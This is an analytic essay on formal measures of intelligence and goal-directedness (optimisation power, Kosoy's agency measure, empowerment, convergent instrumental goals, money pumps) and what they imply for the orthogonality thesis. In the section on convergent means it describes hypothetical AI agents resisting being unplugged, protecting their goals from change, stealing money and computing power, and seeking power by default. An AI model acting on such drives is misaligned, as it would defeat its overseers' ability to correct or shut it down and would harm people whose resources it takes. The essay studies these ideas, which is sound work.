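A rock lies in a field that we have divided into a million equal squares. If we suppose that the rock wants to be in the square where it already is, only one outcome in a million is as good by its own ranking, so it scores about 20 bits. With smaller squares it would score more. The rock has achieved nothing, but it gets a perfect score because we chose its goal after seeing where it was. Yudkowsky raises the same problem with 30 coin flips. Whatever sequence comes up, a mind that wanted that exact sequence would have achieved something with a probability of one in 2^30.

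We might hope to exclude such cases by requiring the agent's preferences to be consistent. The AI researcher Rohin Shah argued that this doesn't exclude anything. His version uses utility functions over whole histories, where a history is the complete sequence of what an agent observes and does. Take any policy π, and define

U(h) = 1 if every action in the history h is the one that π prescribes, and 0 otherwise.

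An agent that follows π gets a utility of 1 whatever its surroundings do, and no other policy can get more. So π maximises expected utility whatever the agent believes about the world. Grace (2021) gives the example of a creature that just twitches on the ground. We can describe it as a perfect maximiser of a utility function that gives 1 for twitching in exactly that way. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* concludes that any observed behaviour is compatible with consistent preferences. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) examines Shah's dispute with Yudkowsky on this point and finds Shah broadly right, but considers the issue more complex than he makes it out to be.

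One response is to allow only goals about how things end up. This would rule out Shah's utility function, which depends on every step along the way, but not the rock's goal, which is about where the rock ends up. It would also rule out some ordinary goals, such as winning a chess tournament without cheating, because a player could end up with the same trophy either way.

### Charging for the goal

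Yudkowsky's own solution is to attribute a goal to something only if this makes its behaviour easier to predict, after allowing for the length of the goal's description. Describing the 30 coin flips takes 30 bits. Saying that a mind wanted that sequence also takes at least 30 bits, since we still have to specify the sequence, so we gain nothing by mentioning a mind. We don't need to attribute a goal to a coin that always lands heads either, because "it always lands heads" predicts as much as "it wants to land heads". But a spectator who knows that Deep Blue is trying to win can predict the result of the game without being able to predict the program's moves.

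This test depends partly on who is doing the predicting. Yudkowsky notes that a sufficiently powerful mind could predict a human by modelling the brain as a machine, without referring to what the human wants. Depending on the predictor makes sense in a guide to when to talk about goals, but it is odd in a measure of intelligence, because a person shouldn't count as less intelligent when neuroscientists get better at predicting them.

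The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy has developed a version that depends less on the observer. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), she proposes a measure of how far any policy is that of an agent pursuing a goal. It considers every utility function that a computer could calculate, and looks for the one that gives the policy the most credit after subtracting a charge for complexity. If we leave out the agent's beliefs for now, we can write the idea as

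A(π) = max over U of [ −log₂ P(a random policy does at least as well as π by U) − K(U) ]

K(U) is the complexity of U in bits, as in universal intelligence. The first term is optimisation power applied to policies instead of outcomes, so a policy scores 10 bits if only one random policy in 1,024 would do as well. The second term is a penalty for the complexity of the goal.

The result depends heavily on what "random" means. Suppose the rock could either move or stay still at each of 1,000 moments, and a random policy is set by a fair coin toss for each moment. The chance of staying still throughout is one in 2^1,000, so the rock scores 1,000 bits. Subtracting the 20 bits it might take to describe the goal of staying still would leave a net score of 980. Kosoy avoids this by making simple policies more probable, just as universal intelligence gives simple environments more weight. "Always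 stay still" then has a probability of about one in 2^20, so the rock scores about 20 bits, and subtracting the 20 bits for its goal leaves about zero.

The twitching creature scores no higher. If its movements follow no pattern and take 1,000 bits to describe, a random policy has about one chance in 2^1,000 of matching them. But Shah's utility function contains a full description of those movements, so it also takes about 1,000 bits to describe, which leaves a score near zero. A paperclip maximiser can score much higher. If it takes 500 bits to define paperclips, and every policy that makes as many of them takes at least 100,000 bits to describe, its score is roughly 99,500. Kosoy interprets the score as the number of bits in the policy's description that contribute to its agency. The score can't be much greater than the length of that description.

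A measure based only on program length gives too little credit to policies that a short program could find by brute force. A program that plays perfect chess by examining every possible continuation isn't much longer than the rules of chess, so even a superb chess player would score low. But that program would take far too long to run. One version of Kosoy's measure therefore counts time and memory as well as length, with a search through 2^n possibilities counting about as much as n bits of length. A player that wins within a reasonable time can then earn a high score, because the brute-force program's running time counts against it. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes the length-based measure as provisional and expected to be replaced by one suited to agents with limited computing power.

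Beliefs can be as contrived as goals. In Leike and Hutter's example, AIXI does nothing because it believes that any action leads to hell. An observer could explain a rock's stillness the same way, by attributing ordinary goals and that belief to it. The full version of Kosoy's measure searches for the best combination of goal and beliefs, and penalizes the complexity of both. It also depends much less on the reference machine than universal intelligence does, since switching machines changes a policy's score by at most a fixed number of bits.

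This measure still gives the paperclip maximiser and the staple maximiser practically equal scores. An agent with human values would not be at a disadvantage to either, even though its goal would take far longer to describe. A policy that promotes human values well also has to contain a lot of information about them, so random policies would rarely match it and the first term would grow as well. The longer description would lower the agent's score only if it included details that never affected what the agent did. In that case the formula would select a simpler utility function without those details and score the agent on that instead.

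### How well a goal predicts choices

Another way to avoid trivial goals is to test how accurately a goal predicts individual choices. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines a measure of this kind, called maximum entropy goal-directedness. It is adapted from inverse reinforcement learning, a field that tries to work out what an agent wants from what it does. The idea is to predict that the agent will tend to choose options with higher utility, while assuming as little else as possible about how it chooses. The better these predictions fit the agent's choices, the more goal-directed it is.

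Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two levers, and only the left one produces a paperclip. Someone who knows nothing about its goals would give each lever a probability of 50%. Someone who thinks it leans towards paperclips might give the left lever 90%. If the agent does choose the left lever 90% of the time, the second person's predictions are better by about 0.53 bits per choice, on average. This comes from comparing the logarithms of the probabilities that the two people gave to whatever happened:

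0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53

If the agent always chose the left lever, and the second person predicted this with certainty, the advantage would be 1 bit. If the agent chose at random, knowing about paperclips wouldn't help predict its choice.

MacDermott and colleagues can apply their measure to a known utility function, a class of candidate utility functions, or a set of variables. The last option would help a tester who suspects that an agent cares about the number of paperclips but doesn't know whether it wants more or fewer. The researchers prove the measure has several properties they consider desirable, and demonstrate their algorithms in small-scale experiments.

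The score also depends on which candidate goals the tester allows. If the tester allows every utility function over histories, one of them will predict the twitching creature's behaviour perfectly. If the list contains only functions of the number of paperclips, the creature will probably score close to zero, but so will an agent that works consistently to cure malaria and is indifferent to paperclips. A low score therefore shows only that none of the goals on the tester's list explains the behaviour.

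A high score isn't necessarily a sign of intelligence either. An agent that always pulls the left lever is fully predictable from its goal, but pulling a lever takes little skill. A beginner at chess, on the other hand, may want to win as badly as a grandmaster does and still make moves that are hard to predict from that goal. Someone who measured only how well the goal predicts the moves might conclude that the beginner doesn't care much about winning.

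### Telling a goal from a mistake

The beginner's case illustrates a general problem. What an agent does depends on both what it wants and how it turns wants into actions, but an observer sees only the actions. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* reports that Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann used this kind of reasoning to argue that an agent's utility function is essentially impossible to determine from behaviour alone.

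The reward avoider from the previous tests always finds the action with the most punishment. We can describe it as a skilled planner that wants punishment, or as an agent that wants reward but whose planning reliably selects the worst option. Both descriptions predict the same action in every situation, so observing more of its behaviour couldn't tell us which is right.

A preference for simple explanations doesn't help much in choosing between the two descriptions. The second differs from the first only by a minus sign in front of the goal and another in front of the planning process, which add only a few bits. Sometimes the simpler explanation is plainly wrong. Suppose a man misses the 8.15 train every morning. We could say that he wants to catch it and keeps underestimating how long the walk takes, or that he wants to miss it. The second explanation is shorter. Most people would prefer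 the first because they see him running and swearing on the platform, but they are relying on what they already know about why people run and swear.

Which explanation we choose affects what we count as stupidity. In the first, the man has a sensible goal and pursues it badly, while in the second he has an odd goal and pursues it very well. We can redescribe any failure of intelligence as success at an unusual goal in this way, so if we credit an agent with whatever goal best fits its behaviour, it can never make a mistake.

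The agent that is indifferent to its own suffering on future Tuesdays presents the same choice. As described, it knows about the pain when it books an agonising operation for a Tuesday, although an observer could think either that it had overlooked the pain or that it didn't care about Tuesdays. It chose well by the ranking it has when it makes the booking, and so deserves a high score, but the booking was a disaster by the ranking it has on the Tuesday itself. The tester has to decide which ranking to use, and optimisation power doesn't determine this.

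An observer can separate goals from errors only by assuming something beyond the behaviour. Kosoy disagrees with Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion, and her measure shows one way to avoid it. It gives credit only for doing well by a goal, so it always describes the reward avoider as a skilled agent that wants punishment, rather than one that wants reward and fails. This amounts to assuming that the agent is competent, which is reasonable for a superintelligence but less so for the man on the platform.

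Even with that assumption, several goals may fit the same agent. Kosoy says there is no standard way to assign a utility function to a rock, but hopes an agent's goal becomes more definite as the agent becomes more capable. She conjectured that if a perfect agent of AIXI's kind is optimal for two utility functions, those functions must be equivalent in a certain mathematical sense. The conjecture was false as stated, though she thinks other versions might be true.

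The discussion beneath *Optimization* adds two common assumptions. One is that goals usually last longer than the period over which we observe them. If an agent leaves by the door, and then by the window when somebody locks the door, we conclude that it wanted to get out. The other is that similar things tend to want similar things, so we can use what we know about other people to interpret a stranger. Both may fail with a new kind of machine, because its goals might change during training and there may be nothing similar enough to compare it with.

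Kosoy also suggests that we can recognise human irrationality because people behave differently once they learn about it. By that criterion, the man has made a mistake if he leaves home earlier after someone times his walk for him. If he carries on as before, we have more reason to think that he likes missing the train. The agent that ignores future Tuesdays would keep its booking however often someone described the operation, so its indifference would count as part of its goal. This criterion assumes that what someone does after learning more is a better guide to what they wanted all along. People who believe that a superintelligence would realise that making paperclips is pointless could agree, and say that we should judge its goal by what it would want after learning everything. But when an agent changes its behaviour after learning something, we may not be able to tell from its actions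 alone whether it had been making a mistake or has acquired a new goal.

### When there is no ranking

The agent with circular preferences has no ranking, because it prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa, and cocoa to tea. We can still try to apply the formula for optimisation power. If the agent ends up with tea, two of the three outcomes are at least as good (tea itself and cocoa), so it scores about 0.58 bits. It gets the same score with coffee or cocoa, because each drink has exactly one other preferred to it, so more skill can't raise its score. If we instead count one drink as at least as good as another whenever a chain of preferences leads from the second up to the first, every drink is at least as good as every other, and the agent always scores 0.

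Yudkowsky concludes that something going round in such a cycle isn't optimising anything. His example comes from evolution, where one version of a gene can displace a second, which displaces a third, which displaces the first. He calls cycling through preferences stupid unless the agent greatly values the states it passes through.

That exception could cover a lot of behaviour that only looks circular. A reader of *Optimization* imagined a prisoner whose jailer offers him food, water or a good book every few hours. His choice varies, because he won't want another meal straight after eating. If each option's description includes what he has recently had, the cycle disappears and his choices fit an ordinary ranking. Shah's construction lets us do this for any agent. We could say that the tea drinker values swapping drinks in the order that it swaps them, which would make it a perfect maximiser.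 Under Kosoy's complexity penalty, it could score only a few bits for this, because the rule for rotating three drinks is very short.

The problem may also be limited to drinks. If the same agent consistently prefers more paperclips to fewer, and cares about nothing else at the steel mill, it can still score 10 bits there. Whether someone could exploit its preferences about drinks to take all its money is a separate question about consistency. But if the agent cared only about tea, coffee and cocoa, it would score the same whichever drink it got, even though it plans as well as the paperclip maximiser.

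## Scoring an agent by the means it acquires

The researcher Jessica Taylor roughly defines an agent as intelligent to the extent that it tends to achieve convergent instrumental goals, which are means useful for a very wide range of final goals. This measure requires neither a reward chosen by the tester, as universal intelligence does, nor knowledge of the agent's own goal, as optimisation power does. Taylor points out that making few staples doesn't make a paperclip maximiser stupid. She suggests measuring what it has in common with a staple maximiser, since the two would behave in much the same way for most of their existence. Both would collect energy, perhaps from whole stars, and they would diverge only when they started using it to make paperclips or staples.

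### What almost every goal requires

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Omohundro called the pursuit of such means a drive, a tendency that advanced AI systems will have unless something explicitly counteracts it. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. The robot can't win if someone unplugs it, so it has a reason to stop them. It also has a reason to store copies of its data in several places. More computing power would improve its play, and money would pay for chess books and tutors, so it should try to get both, by theft if necessary. Finding a better search algorithm takes effort once but helps in every later game, so the robot should look for one early. It should also look for improvements to its own design and protect its goal. It would resist an attempt to make it care about checkers too, because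 it would then play less chess.

The same reasoning works for almost any other goal. In a talk based on the paper and published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro said he didn't care what the goal was, and named space, time, free energy and matter as resources that nearly every agent could use. Bostrom gives a similar list, but he dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. People don't feel driven to fill in their tax returns, even though this helps them achieve most of their goals.

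Bostrom also connects these means with intelligence, because a more intelligent agent is more likely to notice that they would help. A tester using Taylor's measure could put an agent in many environments and record how much energy, knowledge and computing power it ended up with, and whether it was still running. As with universal intelligence, one unlucky failure would barely change the average. The rock that scored 20 bits for lying in its own square would do badly on this measure because it acquires nothing, though it might get some credit for lasting.

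The objection about wealth is more serious here than it was for optimisation power. A gift of a billion dollars, the example in *“Intelligence” vs. other capabilities and resources*, would immediately raise an agent's score, because having the money now counts as success in itself. A tester could start all the agents with equal resources and count only what they add. But a tester who counted only energy and survival might then rank algae above a mathematician, because algae have been turning sunlight into more algae for over a billion years without thinking. Counting knowledge and technology would help, but the tester would then have to decide how to weigh them against energy, and Taylor's rough definition doesn't include those weights.

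### Goals that score badly

An agent that wants to cease existing at once gets one of the lowest possible scores, because it gives up every means it has. Taylor gives dying as fast as possible as a clear example of an especially unintelligent goal. She expects Bostrom and Yudkowsky to agree that such cases exist and that the orthogonality thesis needs conditions to allow for them. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* adds the goal of using as few resources as possible, and describes an AI that destroys itself so that a more capable AI with the same goal can take over. A paperclip maximiser that did this would be acting correctly by its own goal, but on Taylor's measure it might score no better than an agent that just wanted to die.

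Impatience lowers an agent's score too. Suppose a mill makes 100 paperclips a year. Its owner can stop production for a year to rebuild it, and it will then make 300 a year forever. The owner values a paperclip made next year at a fraction d of one made this year, and applies the same discount again for each further year. Starting production now is worth

100 + 100d + 100d² + … = 100/(1 − d)

and rebuilding first is worth 300d/(1 − d), so it is only worth rebuilding if d is greater than 1/3. If d is 0.9, rebuilding is worth 2,700 and starting now is worth 1,000. If d is 0.3, rebuilding is worth about 129 and starting now about 143. The impatient owner therefore leaves the mill as it is, and will make the same decision next year and every year after that. Both owners want paperclips and do the sums correctly, but the patient one ends up with a mill three times as productive.

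Discounting doesn't always stop an agent from expanding, however. Bostrom considers an agent that discounts the future exponentially while its resources grow more slowly. It can still have reason to keep expanding, because it discounts the resources needed to launch a probe in 100 million years by as much as it discounts what the probe would bring back. As with the mill, the decision depends on how quickly each investment brings a return.

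Taylor expects intelligence to increase with patience in most cases, but she thinks a maximally patient agent might waste resources on unlikely ways of preventing the heat death of the universe, when no usable energy will remain. Patience could also go wrong in the mill example. If rebuilding could triple the mill's capacity every year without limit, an owner with d above 1/3 would always do better to rebuild once more, and would never make a paperclip. A real owner would eventually run out of steel, but until then it would score very well on Taylor's measure while achieving nothing by its own standard.

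### Goals that score well

Taylor is more interested in whether some goals make an agent especially intelligent. She imagines a group of agents that all assume Newtonian physics and never learn otherwise. Each wants matter arranged in a certain way. Most of the arrangements do nothing useful, but a few happen to be working quantum computers, which use effects missing from Newtonian physics to solve some problems much faster than ordinary computers. An agent that wants one of these arrangements for its own sake will build quantum computers without knowing what they are. Those computers might then make it possible to create more intelligent agents, which would build more quantum computers. The original agent reasons no better than the others and shares their false belief, but it gets a higher score because of what it wants.

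Taylor admits that this is a strange case, because the agents never correct their physics. In a milder version, some of them like varied and interesting arrangements, which makes them more likely to discover unfamiliar physics. She is unsure whether an agent should get credit for creating more advanced agents that don't share its goal. The advantage also depends on the test environments. If they had many different laws of physics, the arrangement that makes a quantum computer in our world would be useless in most of them.

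The example does show how hard it can be to separate goals from knowledge. Suppose a Newtonian observer watches an agent that understands quantum physics and builds quantum computers because they are useful. The observer might think the agent has an oddly strong taste for certain arrangements of matter. The two have different ontologies, meaning they describe the world in terms of different things and properties. Knowledge in one ontology can look like a final goal in the other. Taylor concludes that even if part of an agent's design looks like a final goal, we can't assume it is independent of the agent's intelligence. She says there may be a design in which no goal makes an agent especially intelligent, but it would be difficult to find.

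Taylor therefore suggests first finding agents of the same design that are equally intelligent, and then looking at how they still differ. The paperclip and staple maximisers differ only in what they make, which we would ordinarily call their final goal. If we altered an agent so that it sometimes dug a ditch and filled it in again, it would acquire less, so Taylor would say it had become less intelligent. A tester using optimisation power could instead say that the agent now wanted to dig ditches.

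Some agents may not have a clear final goal. Taylor suggests that a mouse's brain might only store how good each situation is, without separating means from final goals. We might still be able to infer such an agent's final goals from the values it stores. Suppose an agent at a fork can go left or right, and will stay forever at whichever end it reaches. If it values the left end at 5 and the right end at 3, it should value the fork at 5, because it can get to the left end from there. We could change either end's value and adjust the fork's to match, and the agent's values would still be consistent. Changing only the fork's value would make them inconsistent. The ends therefore look like final goals and the fork like a means. If the paths ran in loops, it would be much less obvious which values we could change freely.

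Taylor's rough guess is that agents with especially intelligent goals will tend to value whatever increases intelligence in the universe. This is close to Nick Land's claim that intelligence itself becomes the goal, but Taylor's obliqueness thesis is only that goals and intelligence are neither fully independent nor fully tied.

### Keeping options open

Instead of listing useful means, a tester could measure the range of futures that they make possible. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, begin with the question of whether it is better to own a corkscrew. Most people would say yes, even if they have no bottle to open. Empowerment, a measure that Klyubin and colleagues introduced in 2005, puts a number on this sort of preparedness. It is the maximum amount of information that an agent's actions could send to its own sensors at some later time:

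E(s) = max I(A; S)

Here s is the agent's present situation, A is its actions and S is what it senses afterwards. I(A; S) is the average number of bits of information S provides about A, and we choose the action probabilities that maximize it.

*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) explains that when every action has a predictable result, an agent that can choose among N distinguishable results has log₂ N bits of empowerment, and an agent whose actions do nothing has none. If the paperclip maximiser has eight switches that each put the mill in a different state, it has 3 bits. If it can't sense any difference between those states, it has 0. Salge and colleagues treat zero empowerment as equivalent to death, so the agent that wants to cease existing is aiming for the lowest score on this measure too.

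However, empowerment measures the options an agent has, regardless of how well it uses them. A fool and a genius with the same eight switches both score 3 bits, because the formula includes everything they could do. To learn about their intelligence, we would have to see which of them gained control of a better-equipped mill. The score also depends on how far ahead we look and how finely the sensors can distinguish results.

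Many of the options that empowerment counts may be useless. Suppose one control panel has 20 switches that each change the colour of a different wall, while another has a single switch that starts or stops production. The first gives the agent 20 bits of empowerment and the second gives it 1. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that an AI assistant trying to maximise a person's empowerment could give them huge influence over things irrelevant to every goal they could have, when another set of controls would have let them achieve all those goals.

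Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare empowerment with a measure by Heitzig and Potham, which starts from a list of goals that a person might have:

Power = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

C(g) is the probability that the person would achieve goal g if they tried, and ζ is a number greater than 1 that favours reliable success. If ζ is 2, someone who could be certain of achieving any one of four goals has 2 bits of power, but someone with an even chance of achieving each has 0. Wall colours add nothing unless a goal on the list mentions them. In the researchers' simulations of random environments, the different scores were correlated but agreed on the best state only about half the time. Replacing empowerment with this measure therefore often changes which state scores best, but someone has to decide which goals belong on the list.

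In 2013, Wissner-Gross and Freer proposed a related idea from physics, the causal entropic force. *The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014) explains that this force pushes a system towards states from which more future paths are available, and that it made a range of simulated systems behave in apparently intelligent ways. The force depends on a time horizon. *Entropically Driven Agents* (2025) describes how the force helps to steer an agent away from constraints, much as a person might avoid dead ends.

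A *Comment* (2013) on the theory argues that if time passes in steps and random disturbances don't vary from place to place, every starting point has the same entropy, so there would be no force to explain the intelligent behaviour. Canessa (2013), in *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702 (2013)*, calls the claimed link between adaptive behaviour and the diversity of future paths "only partially true". Even if the physics were right, paths would count towards the force whether or not they were useful for any goal, so the theory would have the same problem with wall colours as empowerment.

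### A symptom or a definition

A reader of Taylor's proposal objected that pursuing useful means is a result of intelligence and so shouldn't define it. Convergent instrumental goals matter in games with many turns, where a player can use what it gains on one turn in later ones. But an agent can also show intelligence in a game with only one turn, for example by solving a hard maths problem without acquiring anything.

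Taylor replied that games with many turns are generally more important, because tasks such as inventing a new technology take many steps. She is mainly interested in AI systems that might become dangerous by acquiring means. Scoring answers to single questions would have the same drawback as reward, since a system that gave wrong answers on purpose would count as unintelligent. She suggests there might be a measure for single-turn games that avoids this.

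That is a good reason to find the measure useful, but it doesn't answer the objection to calling it a definition. Doctors take people's temperature to look for infection, but a fever isn't an infection, and some infections don't cause one. Acquiring useful means can similarly be evidence of intelligence in an agent with long-term plans, but an agent that finishes its work in one move may be just as intelligent without acquiring any.

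### Which goals count

Whether a means is useful for most goals depends on which goals we include and how we weight them. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, studies this by imagining an agent with a randomly drawn utility function. The draw must treat all outcomes alike, so that swapping the utilities of any two outcomes gives an equally likely utility function. It can't rule out any range of utility functions, and it must have zero chance of producing an agent that is indifferent to everything. In Tarsney's main sense, a means is convergent if such an agent is more likely to choose it than the alternative under every draw that meets these conditions.

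Some of his results support Taylor's approach. In the simplest sense he considers, an agent gains power if it keeps all its existing options and adds at least one more. A random agent is more likely than not to choose a position with more power in this sense. Staying alive usually gives an agent more power in this sense, because a dead agent has only one option left, and a living agent could get roughly the same result by doing nothing. Free information never reduces an agent's options, because the agent can always act as if it hadn't learned anything. Money and energy may do more, by improving the agent's chances whatever it wants. If so, a random agent is practically certain to prefer having them.

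Tarsney notes that the argument about survival is somewhat idealised. It fails completely for the agent that wants to cease existing, because staying alive and doing nothing is very different from being dead.

Most real choices involve giving up some options to gain others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of such choices can be convergent in his sense without more information about agents' goals. An example with ten possible outcomes and two kinds of power illustrates his proof. With a veto, an agent can rule out any one outcome, and the other nine become equally likely. With a boost, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 25%, leaving each of the others at about 8%. The table gives the expected utility of each kind of power for two agents. The one that is easy to please thinks nine outcomes are perfect and one is worthless, while the one that is hard to please thinks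 one is perfect and nine are worthless.

| Agent | Veto | Boost |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Hard to please | 0.11 | 0.25 |

A random agent will probably choose the veto if most agents are easy to please, and the boost if most are hard to please. Treating outcomes alike doesn't settle which kind of agent is more common, because any of the ten outcomes could be the exception for either kind. Two testers could therefore agree about everything two agents had acquired but disagree about which was more intelligent, because they expected different kinds of goals to be common.

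Even treating outcomes alike depends on how we describe them. A draw that treats all Newtonian arrangements of matter alike might not treat all quantum ones alike. Taylor compares this with Bertrand's paradox, in which the probability of an event depends on what we mean by choosing at random. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one metre. If all lengths are equally likely, the probability that a cube's sides are shorter than half a metre is a half. Such a cube has a volume of less than an eighth of a cubic metre, so if all volumes are equally likely, the probability is only an eighth.

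These disagreements matter less when an agent has a chance of gaining almost complete control. If it could bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty, it could satisfy both easy and demanding goals. Tarsney therefore thinks convergence is more informative about agents with a good chance of gaining that much power than about agents in a world where many rivals hold one another in check. On Taylor's measure, we could confidently rank an agent that controlled all the world's resources above one that controlled a single steel mill. Ranking two rival mill owners would be much harder if one had more energy and the other more knowledge.

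### Goals that need few means

Bostrom describes the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its brain. On Taylor's measure it has become less intelligent, which seems right, but digesting that part wasn't a mistake, since the larva no longer needs it. Bostrom also points out that an agent with reliable expert advisers may need little knowledge of its own. A low score may therefore only mean that an agent can get what it wants with few means.

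Many goals that seem modest could still justify acquiring vast resources. Bostrom argues that an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could, after making them, keep using extra resources to check that there really were 32, as long as it had no better use for those resources. The same could be true of an agent that wants to cease existing. If it wants to stop existing at once, it will use the quickest method. If it wants to make sure that it never exists again, it may first try to gain enough power to destroy every backup copy and every factory that could rebuild it. An agent that wants never to exist again could therefore score as high as a paperclip maximiser, even though its goal isn't obviously more sensible than wanting to stop existing at once.

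The test agent that wants to stop existing immediately plans as well as the others. If it couldn't switch itself off, and someone credibly promised to switch it off once it had built a steel mill, it would build the mill as competently as the paperclip maximiser. Its goal normally requires few means, so its low score doesn't show that the agent is stupid. We could still call the goal unintelligent in the narrow sense that an agent pursuing it will usually acquire few generally useful means.

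This measure gives little support to the view that making paperclips is a stupid goal. The paperclip maximiser scores very well, and the staple maximiser should do equally well unless one product takes more resources to make. An agent that wanted energy and knowledge for their own sake might do better than both, because it wouldn't have to use any up making paperclips or staples. The agent that is indifferent to its own suffering on future Tuesdays might not save up for painkillers to take on a Tuesday, but it would score nearly as high as it would without that indifference, since money and health are useful on the other six days. The agent with circular preferences among tea, coffee and cocoa can do as well as the others if it has some use for wealth and loses nothing by swapping drinks.

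## Scoring an agent by the consistency of its preferences

The agent with circular preferences acquired means as well as the others did, provided that it lost nothing by swapping drinks. Now suppose a trader charges $1 per swap. The agent prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa, and cocoa to tea, and it will pay $1 to get a drink it prefers. It starts with tea, then pays to swap the tea for cocoa, the cocoa for coffee, and the coffee for tea. Each swap gave it a drink it preferred, but it now has the tea it began with and $3 less, and the trader can repeat the cycle.

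Philosophers call this a money pump, and many conclude that something is wrong with the preferences themselves, whatever they are about. This suggests scoring an agent lower when its preferences defeat one another. Such a test examines the agent's own ranking of outcomes, whereas universal intelligence assigns the agent a goal and optimisation power takes its ranking as given.

### A pump that works on an agent with foresight

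An agent that knew about all three offers in advance could avoid being exploited. It would foresee that if it accepted the second offer, it would also accept the third and end up with tea and $3 less. So it would stop after paying $1 for cocoa, which it prefers to tea and was willing to buy at that price. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Johan Gustafsson accepts this objection, because losing money to someone who knows more than you isn't necessarily irrational. He therefore designs a series of offers that the agent can know about from the start.

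The agent again has tea. It can first pay $1 to keep the tea and receive no further offers. If it refuses, it can swap the tea for coffee for free, and if it refuses that too, it can swap the tea for cocoa for free. The agent reasons backwards from the last offer, where it would take the cocoa. The second offer is therefore a choice between coffee and cocoa, and it would take the coffee. That makes the first offer a choice between coffee and tea with $1 less. The agent prefers the tea, so it pays. It could have kept the tea for nothing by refusing all three offers, but it knows that its later self wouldn't refuse them. If the agent's preferences among the drinks stay the same when a little money comes with each, Gustafsson can extend the series until the agent pays over a million dollars.

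The agent might object that tea it paid for is a different outcome from tea it got free, and that it never said how it ranked the two. We can remove any circle of preferences by describing outcomes finely enough, much as we can fit a utility function to any behaviour. Gustafsson answers this by treating two outcomes as the same if a rational agent would have to be indifferent between them. This saves the argument, but the test isn't purely about form, because testers have to decide which differences an agent may reasonably care about before they can call it inconsistent.

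### What the axioms require

The standard account of consistent preferences comes from a theorem by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. It concerns preferences among lotteries, where a lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, lists its four axioms, which in words are roughly these:

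- Completeness. Given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity. If X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- Independence. If the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble with some chance of X to the same gamble with Y in place of X.
- Continuity. If the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse than Y.

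According to the theorem, an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The preferences determine this function except for its zero point and unit, which can differ as they do between Celsius and Fahrenheit. No utility function fits the agent with circular preferences, because tea would need a higher utility than itself.

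"More paperclips is better" satisfies every axiom if we give each paperclip one unit of utility and consider only lotteries with finite numbers of paperclips. Every lottery then has an expected number of paperclips, and these numbers can always be put in order, so the preferences are complete and transitive. For independence, suppose X yields 50 paperclips on average and Y yields 40. If a gamble yields X half the time, replacing X with Y lowers the expected number of paperclips by 5, whatever happens in the other half. For continuity, suppose the agent can have 10 paperclips for certain or gamble between 1,000 and none. The gamble is better if the chance of 1,000 is above 1%, and worse if it is below.

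The same calculation works for staples, the happiness of everyone alive, or having as few paperclips as possible. An agent violates the axioms if it prefers paperclips to staples, staples to pins, and pins to paperclips, but it can rank the three in any order. A kind person who couldn't decide between two charities might fail this test, even though a tyrant who consistently wants as much suffering as possible would pass.

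An agent that assigns infinite value to an outcome can violate continuity, whether or not the outcome involves paperclips. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales 2023) describes an AI system that assigns infinite disvalue to the suffering of infinitely many people. It would pay the same amount to avoid a 10% chance of this as a 0.01% chance, which violates continuity. A paperclip maximiser that assigned infinite value to an endless supply of paperclips would behave similarly. Bales points out that nobody has found a money pump for continuity. The agent may pay a penny to remove a tiny risk, but it gets the reduction in risk in return, so the loss isn't guaranteed.

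An agent indifferent to everything also satisfies all four axioms, and no trader could get it to pay for anything. Intelligence must therefore involve more than consistency. Consistency might still be a sign of intelligence in agents that have many choices to make and care how they turn out.

### Why consistency might require intelligence

Jessica Taylor argues that only capable agents can come close to satisfying the axioms in a complicated world. If an agent's options differ in 20 yes-or-no features, it has about a million options and 550 billion pairs to compare. An agent that compared each pair by rules of thumb would probably contradict itself somewhere. Calculating the expected utility of every option would avoid contradictions, but in a realistic environment this takes far more computing power than any agent has. Weaker agents have to use cruder shortcuts, so their preferences and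 beliefs tend to be further from what the axioms require.

Taylor also thinks money pumps suggest that extremely intelligent agents will tend towards preferences that roughly satisfy the axioms. If so, it is awkward to combine low intelligence with consistent preferences, or high intelligence with very inconsistent ones. She concludes that the strong form of orthogonality is false. She also doubts the weak form, because she thinks there is a limit to how intelligent an agent with very inconsistent preferences can be.

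A dim paperclip maximiser looks like a counterexample. It always prefers more paperclips to fewer, so its final goal is perfectly consistent, even if it makes a mess of deciding which factory to build. We could say that the inconsistency is in its estimates and not in its goal. Taylor would reply that this division is partly arbitrary, because beliefs and values can stand in for each other. Suppose one agent thinks there is a 1/2 chance of a strike at the steelworks and values paperclips equally either way. Another thinks the chance is 2/3 but gives paperclips made during a strike half the value. For any plan, let s be the number of paperclips it yields if there is a strike, and n the number if there isn't. The first agent's expected utility is

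½s + ½n

and the second's is

⅔ × ½s + ⅓n = ⅓s + ⅓n

The second total is always two-thirds of the first, so the two agents rank every plan in the same order. Nobody could tell from their choices which had the odd belief and which had the odd value.

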